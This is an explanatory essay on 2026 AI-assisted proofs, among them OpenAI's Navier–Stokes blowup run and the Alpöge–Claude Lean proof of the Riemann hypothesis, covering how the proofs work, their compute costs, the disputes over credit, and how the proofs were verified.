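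That proof also depends on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10. Four other papers cite the zero-free strip. Using earlier findings in later work is one sign of building understanding, but it isn't clear whether the model carried these results from one problem to another or OpenAI's staff supplied them.

Matrix multiplication is a stronger example. The school method for multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and later work reduced it to about 2.37. In October the model reached 9/4 (2.25), and Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that it used a completely different approach. For n = 1,000, an exponent of 3 gives a billion steps and an exponent of 9/4 gives about 5.6 million, ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous.

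Seven weeks later OpenAI proved that no method can beat 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in his field. The October construction had reached the exact answer, which suggests that it captured something essential about the problem. A model that only tried variations on the old approach might have lowered the record by a few thousandths, as people had done for years.

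The Unique Games Conjecture is the clearest case of a new construction. It implies that many known approximation methods are the best possible. One of these splits the points of a graph into two groups so that many edges run between them, and always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, doing even slightly better is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

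Proofs of this kind use codes, which represent a candidate solution so redundantly that a test can expose a wrong one by reading a few symbols. The standard long code lists the value of every yes-or-no function of the message, so a three-bit message becomes 256 symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for years, read the model's proof the evening it was released. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and builds it up recursively.

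People had also been making progress on the conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumors of an AI proof. The hours of AI reasoning therefore followed years of human work, much as with Yuen's problem.

Lean has checked the proof, but Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. She had to ask Astra for reasonable statements of what the test guarantees, which it assembled from claims scattered through the text. The paper also relies on earlier work without discussing why that work applies despite known impossibility results. Her assessment of the code is a first impression, and she still thinks there may be a proof that uses the half-space code, which she considers more natural than the model's code.

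## Navier–Stokes in 88 hours: ten thousand agents sharing results

A month before its mostly single-agent October release, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on a more famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

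In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Proving any one of the four statements in the official description settles the problem. Under statements A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in infinite space and in a space that repeats periodically. Under statements C and D, the flow can break down in those two settings, and a smooth outside force, such as the push of a propeller, may act on it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

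### An infinite speed from a smooth force

Any flow solves the equations if we can choose the force freely, because we can calculate the force it needs and apply it. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs such a flow for every positive viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). The fluid starts at rest, and its total energy stays bounded.

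A vortex at the center spirals inward and gets thinner. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and the fluid's speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The height shrinks slightly more slowly than the radius. If we ignore h, each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes 10 times narrower and 10 times shorter, and its fluid moves 10 times faster. The volume is then 1,000 times smaller and the energy per unit of volume is 100 times larger, so the core contains a tenth of its earlier energy. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

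The vortex has to join a calmer flow outside, and in the ring between them the momentum doesn't balance. An outside force that made up the difference would become infinite. The proof instead adds small oscillating waves, called pulses, whose velocity averages to zero around the ring. Where the fluid in a pulse moves outward, it also rotates slightly faster than its surroundings, and where it moves inward, it rotates slightly slower. Both movements carry rotation outward, so their effects add up instead of canceling. The pulses start from an exponentially small push and grow by taking energy from the vortex, then viscosity damps them out. They supply the missing momentum, and a long series of corrections removes the remaining errors until the force is smooth.

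The vortex and the pulses depend on each other. Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* that making a pulse *a* times as strong multiplies the momentum it carries by *a*². Because *a*² is never negative, the main pulses can supply momentum only in a limited range of directions, and the vortex needs a shape that keeps the missing momentum within that range.

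### The run in order

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and decided to try the model on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could message other agents in their group.

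The researchers gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statement A or B and looked for a proof that flows stay smooth, while others received C or D and looked for a breakdown. Most mathematicians had guessed in advance which answer to the unit distance conjecture was right, but here nobody had to guess.

The researchers also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and found a flow that develops a singularity without any outside force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* contains the proof.

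This result surprised the researchers and convinced them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, included the Euler solution in the agents' prompts, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings, and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. They also replaced the model with a further trained version when one became available.

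The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents and had received this kind of guidance. It found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent another 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean.

### What 88 hours leaves out

The BBC's headline was "OpenAI says it cracked 90-year-old maths problem in 88 hours", according to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed "A worried Belgian researcher". The number is correct, but it measures elapsed time, and the token count gives a very different impression:

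130 billion tokens ÷ 10,000 agents = 13 million tokens per agent

13 million ÷ 24 million tokens a year = about half a year

130 billion ÷ 24 million tokens a year = about 5,400 years

By the inner-speech conversion, each agent wrote, on average, half a year's worth of one person's thoughts, and together they wrote more than 5,000 years' worth. The average is rough because OpenAI gives the number of agents only to the nearest power of ten and doesn't say how many worked the whole time.

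If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours. To do the same amount of work at the same pace, a single agent would have needed a century of running day and night, and 1,000 agents would have needed about five weeks. So the 88-hour time depended largely on how much hardware OpenAI was willing to use.

The 88 hours also include time that most of the agents spent on something else. The Euler group worked for 50 hours and can't have started before the first agents did, so at most about 38 hours were left for the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes.

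The run used more than twenty times as many tokens as the August formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars. Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens from the wider effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price, which is consistent with Bubeck's figure, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

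| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 300 billion |
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Years of one person's inner speech | 5,400 | 12,500 |

The last column matters because OpenAI didn't know beforehand which problem it would solve. Its announcement reports solutions only to the Euler and Navier–Stokes problems, so failed attempts probably used much of the other 170 billion tokens.

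### Where the findings accumulated

Thirteen million tokens is thirteen times the size of Claude Fable 5.1's context window. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of its internal model's window, but probably no agent could fit all of its own work in it, let alone the other agents' work.

The agents used messages to share some of what they found. Each sent about 270 on average, or one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote, so unless the messages were very long, most of the agents' writing was not in messages. Even so, the agents sent far more messages than any of them could read. If a message averaged 500 tokens, the 2.7 million messages would total 1.35 billion tokens. An agent could know only a small part of what its group had found, so it needed some way to learn which part mattered.

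The summaries written with Codex addressed this problem between groups. They carried the same risks as compaction but could combine ideas from groups with opposite goals. An obstacle that stopped one group from proving that flows stay smooth could have helped another look for a breakdown, much as in the unit distance record. OpenAI hasn't said whether that happened, or which findings the summaries contained.

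The Euler solution is the clearest case of an early result influencing later work, though it's unclear how much of its mathematics the agents reused. Both proofs rely on a flow that amplifies small, localized waves, but in the Navier–Stokes proof a collapsing vortex produces the infinite speed, and the waves only repair the vortex's momentum balance. The agents could also have learned about such waves from the literature, since OpenAI's paper cites work on them by Lifschitz and Hameiri and by Friedlander and Vishik. The Euler solution did lead the researchers to move agents away from the other problems.

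Later work also built on earlier work through those human decisions. Besides redirecting the agents, people chose the easier problems, decided when the groups should exchange findings, and wrote or commissioned the prompts. The Belgian essay criticizes the paper for naming only "OpenAI" as its author, because readers can't tell what the staff contributed and what the agents did.

The agents' findings probably didn't accumulate in the model's weights. The replacement model had more training, but OpenAI doesn't say that this included the run's own results. If it didn't, the new model received all the agents' earlier findings as text, and the work continued. This is some evidence for the optimists' view that notes can substitute for learning, at least over four days and with many agents taking them.

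A single long chain of thought could do some of the same things. It can use its own earlier text instead of messages from other agents, compact its record, and set itself an easier problem first. But it can't easily start over from an opposite assumption, because its earlier work stays in its context and can interfere, as Gu and colleagues found. It also has no other agent to notice that a different problem has become more promising, and it would take a century to write as much as the ten thousand agents did.

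On the other hand, it would be easier to keep the parts of a proof consistent in a single chain. Whoever designed the vortex had to know what the pulses could supply. In a group of 10,000, either that information reached the right agents or the same agent worked on both parts, and we can't tell which from the published account. OpenAI also hasn't published a run with fewer agents or without the Euler solution, so we can't say which kind of sharing was necessary.

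### The work that came before

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a likely singularity of the Euler equations in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. Their example depends on fluid interacting with a wall, and the Millennium problem has no walls. Most later attempts also relied on computers.

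Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach, which began with Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation. As Terence Tao (2026) describes it, they repeatedly add small, localized, high-frequency waves to an existing flow. The flow amplifies each new wave exponentially until that wave dominates the flow and amplifies the next one.

A simple example shows how this produces a singularity. Suppose each layer of waves moves half as fast as the one before and varies over a quarter of the distance. The speeds 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to only 2. But the rate at which the velocity changes from place to place doubles with each layer, from 1 to 2 to 4, without limit. If each layer also takes half as long to grow as the previous one, infinitely many layers can form in a finite time.

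Each layer satisfies the equations only approximately, and the outside force absorbs the errors. Laín-Sanclemente (2026) explains in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* that adding more layers to cancel the roughest parts of the force can make it smoother. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a singularity for the Euler equations, but the force was too rough for the Millennium problem. With Fan Zheng, they also extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity.

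Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then made the force smooth for the Euler equations, with much help from Claude and OpenAI's models. Buckmaster wrote that progress was slow for most of a year, but by August 22 they had a proof that Lean accepted. He called the first version a model produced "the most horrendous I have ever read".

Experts differ on how much OpenAI's proof owes to this line of work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. Laín-Sanclemente, who has written papers with both men, lists OpenAI's two proofs among the uses of their method. But Lei and Ren contrast the constructions by Alpöge and Buckmaster, in which each layer amplifies a finer one, with OpenAI's, in which pulses supply momentum to a vortex that is already collapsing.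 OpenAI's survey of earlier work leaves out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

The vortex looks like a different mechanism, since it keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks, and Laín-Sanclemente treats solutions of that kind as the main alternative to a cascade. Still, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that an outside force could help mathematicians reach a singularity, when few others were trying this. So the agents did more than complete the last step of somebody else's program. But only a handful of people had worked on forced singularities, for about five years, so the agents didn't replace 90 years of work on the route they took.

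Other mathematicians have begun to work through the proof. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), Lei and Ren call it "a major advance" and say that they add no original mathematics. They offer a simpler model of the vortex's core, and their second part needs fewer intermediate corrections. Their version is easier to follow but longer, with two papers that fill more than 280 pages, compared with about 165 for OpenAI's.

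### The credit dispute

Buckmaster released the Euler result late on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. He said that he and Alpöge had to publish early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI, and he apologized that one of their papers could "only be described as AI slop". He questioned whether OpenAI had rushed into a research direction it learned about from their work, and whether the material they had put into Codex had played a role. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also alleged Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?"

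OpenAI acknowledges that the rumor prompted its effort and that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before they published it, but it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Bubeck told reporters that the company had not used Buckmaster and Alpöge's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize money.

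Some of the evidence favors OpenAI. It started work on all the open Millennium problems, as one would expect after a vague rumor, and its agents solved the Euler problem without a force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. But only OpenAI can check what its models trained on. Even a rumor without any mathematics may have helped by persuading the company to spend millions of dollars on problems it had not expected to solve that week.

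Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 Fields medalists signed an open letter on September 11 criticizing AI laboratories for putting speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on understanding.

In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu proved that a singularity can form without an outside force in a periodic space (*Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, 2026). The disagreement over credit still shows in their references, which include Buckmaster's September statement but not OpenAI's earlier proof for infinite space. Tao describes their proof as human-readable and notes that they had heavy AI assistance and a Lean version (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

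On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard the version without an outside force as the real problem. As of November 21, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the numerical calculation the proof depends on.

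## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked before it was understood

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, the same day he and Buckmaster posted their Navier–Stokes proof. He had found it with Claude and published it as computer code, without a paper, and he admitted that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of it. Other mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was correct, but two weeks later they could explain only some of it.

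### Zeros and primes

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is about the zeta function. For any number s above 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For s = 2 the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains how Leonhard Euler rewrote it as a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^−s) × 1/(1 − 3^−s) × 1/(1 − 5^−s) × …

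The zeta function's sum over whole numbers equals its product over primes because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. We can see this in a weighted count that the proof also uses. Take every power of a prime up to some number y. If n is a power of the prime p, it contributes log p × (y/n − 1), using the natural logarithm. The total should be close to

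y log y − 1.577y + 1.838

For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Their total is 9.114, and the formula gives 9.092. If the hypothesis holds, the difference stays within about 0.046√y, according to the illustrated guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). At y = 10 that limit is about 0.146, and the actual difference is 0.023. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like y^0.6, which would eventually exceed the limit.

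Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes with a given remainder, such as those ending in 7.

### Six weeks of work

Anthropic had already set Claude to work on the hypothesis in August. Scientific American reports that the model tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 agents, while the staff did little more than encourage it to "keep going". Claude found no proof, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, a result Anthropic published. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to extend those methods to a proof of the hypothesis. Even proving that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would leave room for exceptions, because the share is a limit. Perfect squares, for example, make up 0% of whole numbers in the limit, although there are infinitely many of them.

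The successful attempt started from OpenAI's October 6 release, in which Alpöge recognized one argument as a weaker form of a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline from Alpöge that runs from that day to November 16, which is 41 days, or just under 1,000 hours of elapsed time. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine wrote of months of repeated, expert-guided work, which presumably includes Alpöge's earlier work with Claude.

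Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published the number of sessions, agents or tokens, or the cost. Häggström writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that Alpöge used an unreleased model. The two Fermat runs used about 460 and 1,050 tokens per line of Lean. At those rates, writing 17 million lines would take, very roughly, 8 to 18 billion tokens, not counting the search for the argument.

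Alpöge chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas he had found in a simpler setting, where one of them gave a very short proof of a famous relative of the hypothesis, and he guided Claude to a situation in which the same ideas might work for the primes. Claude continued from there and, Alpöge wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Much of the argument uses the theory of automorphic forms on large groups, which he says he knows little about. For some of those steps he paraphrased an AI-written summary and warned that his paraphrase might make no sense.

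The argument Alpöge started from wasn't public in August, and the model may have improved since, so his steering may not explain all of the difference between August and November. Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, ranks Alpöge above perhaps anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. Calegari doesn't know how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power, but guesses it is some of both.

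### How the proof works

Stepanov's method proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, number systems with finitely many elements. It limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a polynomial that vanishes many times at every point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes 10 times at each point, the curve has at most 100 points, and a higher multiplicity at the same degree would lower that limit.

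Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, as a long chain of theta lifts. Automorphic forms are highly symmetric functions, such as the modular forms used in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A theta lift turns an automorphic form on one group into an automorphic form on another. In the proof, each lift plays the role of one unit of multiplicity.

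Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs", but added that the number could hardly have been anything else. In Stepanov's method, too, the multiplicity grows like the square root of the size of the field.

The chain leads to a limit on weighted prime sums like the one above. The illustrated guide describes the rest of the proof in three steps:

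- For a suitable combination of these sums, the proof shows that the deviation from the expected value stays below y^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as we like. The limit holds throughout a stretch from Y to Y^(3/2), such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such stretches as far out as we like.
- A zero with real part above 1/2 would add a wave that rises above this limit somewhere in a late enough stretch. The limit only needs to work from above, because a wave goes up as well as down. The proof combines the sums so that the wave can't cancel out.
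- The zeros are symmetric about the line, so a zero to the left of it would have a partner to the right. As there are none on the right, all of them lie on the line.

The second and third steps use well-understood analysis. The difficulty is in the first, which also needs Galois representations and bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory, both established parts of number theory.

Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered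 the most fields (effectively 12) and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29%). These numbers are rough because the sorting relied on file names and the names of results.

He compares Claude's approach to the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by searching far more moves than a person could. But a wide range of fields doesn't show how Claude found the argument, and a brute-force search would probably not have produced a chain of exactly √X lifts. Using theta lifts in place of multiplicity looks more like Tao's second possibility, a new connection made from existing tools. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough to judge yet what new ideas it contains.

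### Checking 17 million lines

The release consisted of 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Alpöge also had a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the claim did.

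Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it could depend on a bug in Lean. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

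The third question matters because a term could be redefined in a library without readers noticing, making the theorem easier to prove than it appears. The community therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, where experts had already vetted the definition. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.

To guard against bugs, several groups ran the proof through checkers that share no code with Lean's own. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of them, nanoda, accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. Nanoda took less than 28 minutes on the machine that Sutherland (2026) used for *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Claude wrote another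 of the checkers, con-leche. Claude's authorship is less worrying because the other checkers agreed with con-leche, which also comes with a formal argument that it can't accept a false proof.

People can use a theorem once they know it is true, even if no one can explain the proof. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev conjectured that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 outweigh those that leave remainder 1, when larger primes are given less weight in a particular way. Mathematicians had long known that this conjecture is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for one L-function, so it is now a theorem. In *On the Fujii conjectures*, Neroli (2026) used the same case to disprove a 1988 conjecture about other ways of weighting the primes and to prove a second.

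### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long. It proves the same five theorems as the original and is less than 1/200 as long. Rubinstein's group had checked it by the next day, and six kernels (the core programs that check each step) accepted it. It isn't clear how much of the rewriting Claude did.

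Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify the argument massively, and at least the code shrank within five days. The length of the first version was therefore a poor measure of how deep the theorem is. Agents working on the Fermat proof had also produced large amounts of duplicated code, and removing duplicates takes no insight into why a theorem is true. But duplication alone could explain a 200-fold reduction only if it were much worse than in the Fermat code, so the rewriting probably simplified some of the arguments too.

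Shorter code can be harder to understand, because programmers can shorten it by using denser commands and leaving out explanations. Sernau's team also released an edition meant for reading, which at 300,000 lines is about four times as long as the compact one. At 40 lines a page, even the compact edition would fill 1,900 pages.

Being able to say which steps would still work in a related problem would be better evidence of understanding. Alpöge expects the method to prove the Extended Riemann Hypothesis as well, given more time. If a mathematician can see from the main idea how to do that, the idea explains something, and we will have learned much more than if a model first has to produce another few million lines.

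### The argument over proof and understanding

The New York Times quoted the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad as calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees. He tells his students that understanding is the goal and that mathematics isn't a race to be first "by button pressing", but he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks Conrad's objection comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it.

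Calegari borrows Daniel Litt's analogy of mathematics as a library that contains every possible book. In this analogy, Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. Calegari's post ends with the line "Now the work on RH can begin." After a commenter objected, he agreed that his wording of the analogy made Alpöge sound too passive.

Another commenter pointed out that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, although mathematicians accept it. But the people who wrote each part of the classification presumably understood it, while the Riemann proof may contain steps that no one has ever thought through.

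Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, had written without AI. Readers using AI models soon reported problems in it. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Calegari doubts it will work, though he doesn't put much weight on the reported errors, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix. Even if a human author could explain every page of such a proof, readers would still be unsure whether the theorem was true, whereas a check in Lean lets them be sure without an explanation.

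In this case, Lean dealt with the complaint about checking in the September letter from 25 Fields medalists. Calegari thinks attribution matters less than people suppose, since Alpöge isn't claiming credit for the proof in the traditional sense. The letter's complaint about passing on understanding still applies in full. Zador repeats a common description of such proofs as sterile, because they settle a question without teaching anyone anything. He suggests that we feel we understand a theory when it is small enough to run in our heads.

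Some people hope that models will also explain the proof, and models are already doing much of this work. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof, which had 164 pages one day after the release and 265 a day later. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote Dunn's introduction to the zeta function. Kit Yates, a British mathematician, thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), a reference to a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Go players did learn from AlphaGo's moves, but a single move is much easier to study than 1,900 pages. Asking a model to explain OpenAI's proofs had helped Moshkovitz but hardly helped Yuen.

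### What mathematicians could explain by early December

On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

The written accounts so far explain the end of the argument much better than the beginning. Rubinstein's guide shows in the language of classical number theory how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements. It proves none of them outright, though it works through the simplest case in full.

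*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) shortens the analysis the most. Its derivation uses a sum over inert primes, which are primes that don't split into factors in a chosen larger number system, such as 3 and 7 in the Gaussian integers. Holtz needs an average of this sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. But she states that she does not derive the central arithmetic bound. So when the paper appeared on December 2, readers could follow why an upper bound on the prime sums implies the hypothesis, but they still had to rely on Lean for the bound itself.

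### Which years the proof replaced

Forecasts give a rough measure of how much searching the proof saved. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. By these estimates, six weeks of work by Alpöge and Claude replaced between 9 and 24 years of searching. Many of the Metaculus forecasts were probably out of date, as Mowshowitz notes, so even the lower figure may be too high.

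The work depended on years of earlier thought. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude could learn that theory in training because people had already developed it, some of it while studying problems related to the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had also prepared for years. As a student, he planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might be useful for it.

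Most of the work of understanding why the theorem holds is still to come, and Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the proof will take years. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute requires formal publication and at least two years of public scrutiny before it awards the prize.

In earlier cases, the people who found a proof had usually come to understand it while searching for it. Someone who found a proof after twenty years of failed attempts would know why those attempts had failed and could give a lecture course on the proof. Alpöge has the proof but is still studying it, and he plans to write a proper account and give talks once he can explain it.

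## Physics and biology: what thinking can settle without an experiment

Lean confirmed the Riemann proof before Alpöge could fully explain it, but a model working on physics or biology rarely has an automatic checker like Lean. In theoretical physics, people can often check a result by hand or against known laws, so a model can still settle some questions by thinking. In biology, somebody usually has to run an experiment.

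### A formula for gluons

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when they collide, physicists calculate scattering amplitudes, numbers that give the probability of each outcome. A gluon's helicity (its spin relative to its direction of motion) is either plus or minus. By a standard textbook argument, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus, at least at tree level, where physicists keep only the simplest processes.

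Each gluon has a polarization vector, and every term in the amplitude multiplies these vectors in pairs, either with one another or with the gluons' momenta. With only one minus gluon, we can choose polarization vectors whose products with one another are all zero, so each has to pair with a momentum. But a term for n gluons contains at most n − 2 momenta. With six gluons, at least two polarization vectors must therefore pair with each other, which makes every term zero. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in this argument.

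The gap is that this choice makes some of the vectors infinite in what is called the half-collinear regime. Each gluon's momentum can be split into two parts, and in this regime one part points the same way for every gluon while the other varies. This can't happen in real collisions, because in ordinary spacetime one part determines the other. It requires complex-valued momenta or a mathematical space with two dimensions of time. So no collider could test the result directly, but physicists hope to use simple formulas of this kind to find hidden structure in the theory.

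Three of the physicists, Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara, already suspected that these amplitudes weren't always zero. Skinner had spent a year on them, according to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*. Guevara's hand calculations went up to six gluons, where the expression has 32 terms, but the group couldn't simplify it. When they gave it to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, "it just fumbled", Strominger says in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

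In January 2026 Strominger tried again at OpenAI, where his former student Alex Lupsasca now worked. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, simplified the expressions for the case in which the minus gluon comes in and the plus gluons go out. It then conjectured a formula for any number n of gluons. Leaving out some standard factors, the amplitude is

(s₂ + t₂)/2 × (s₃ + t₃)/2 × … × (sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)/2

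Each s and each t is +1 or −1. Each s compares the momenta of two neighboring gluons, and each t compares the minus gluon's momentum with the combined momentum of some of the others. If the signs in any pair disagree, the amplitude is zero. Otherwise it is +1 or −1.

The pattern came from only four cases, with three to six gluons. GPT-5's wrong formula for the sixth Olympiad problem had also fitted the small cases, so this conjecture needed a proof.

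### What the twelve hours added

A more powerful internal system produced the proof in about 12 hours. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes it as a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2, meaning that a program organized the model's work, while the physicists' paper calls it a new internal model. OpenAI adds that the system arrived at the same formula itself, so it may have repeated the discovery as well as proving it. The company gives no token count, so we know only the elapsed time.

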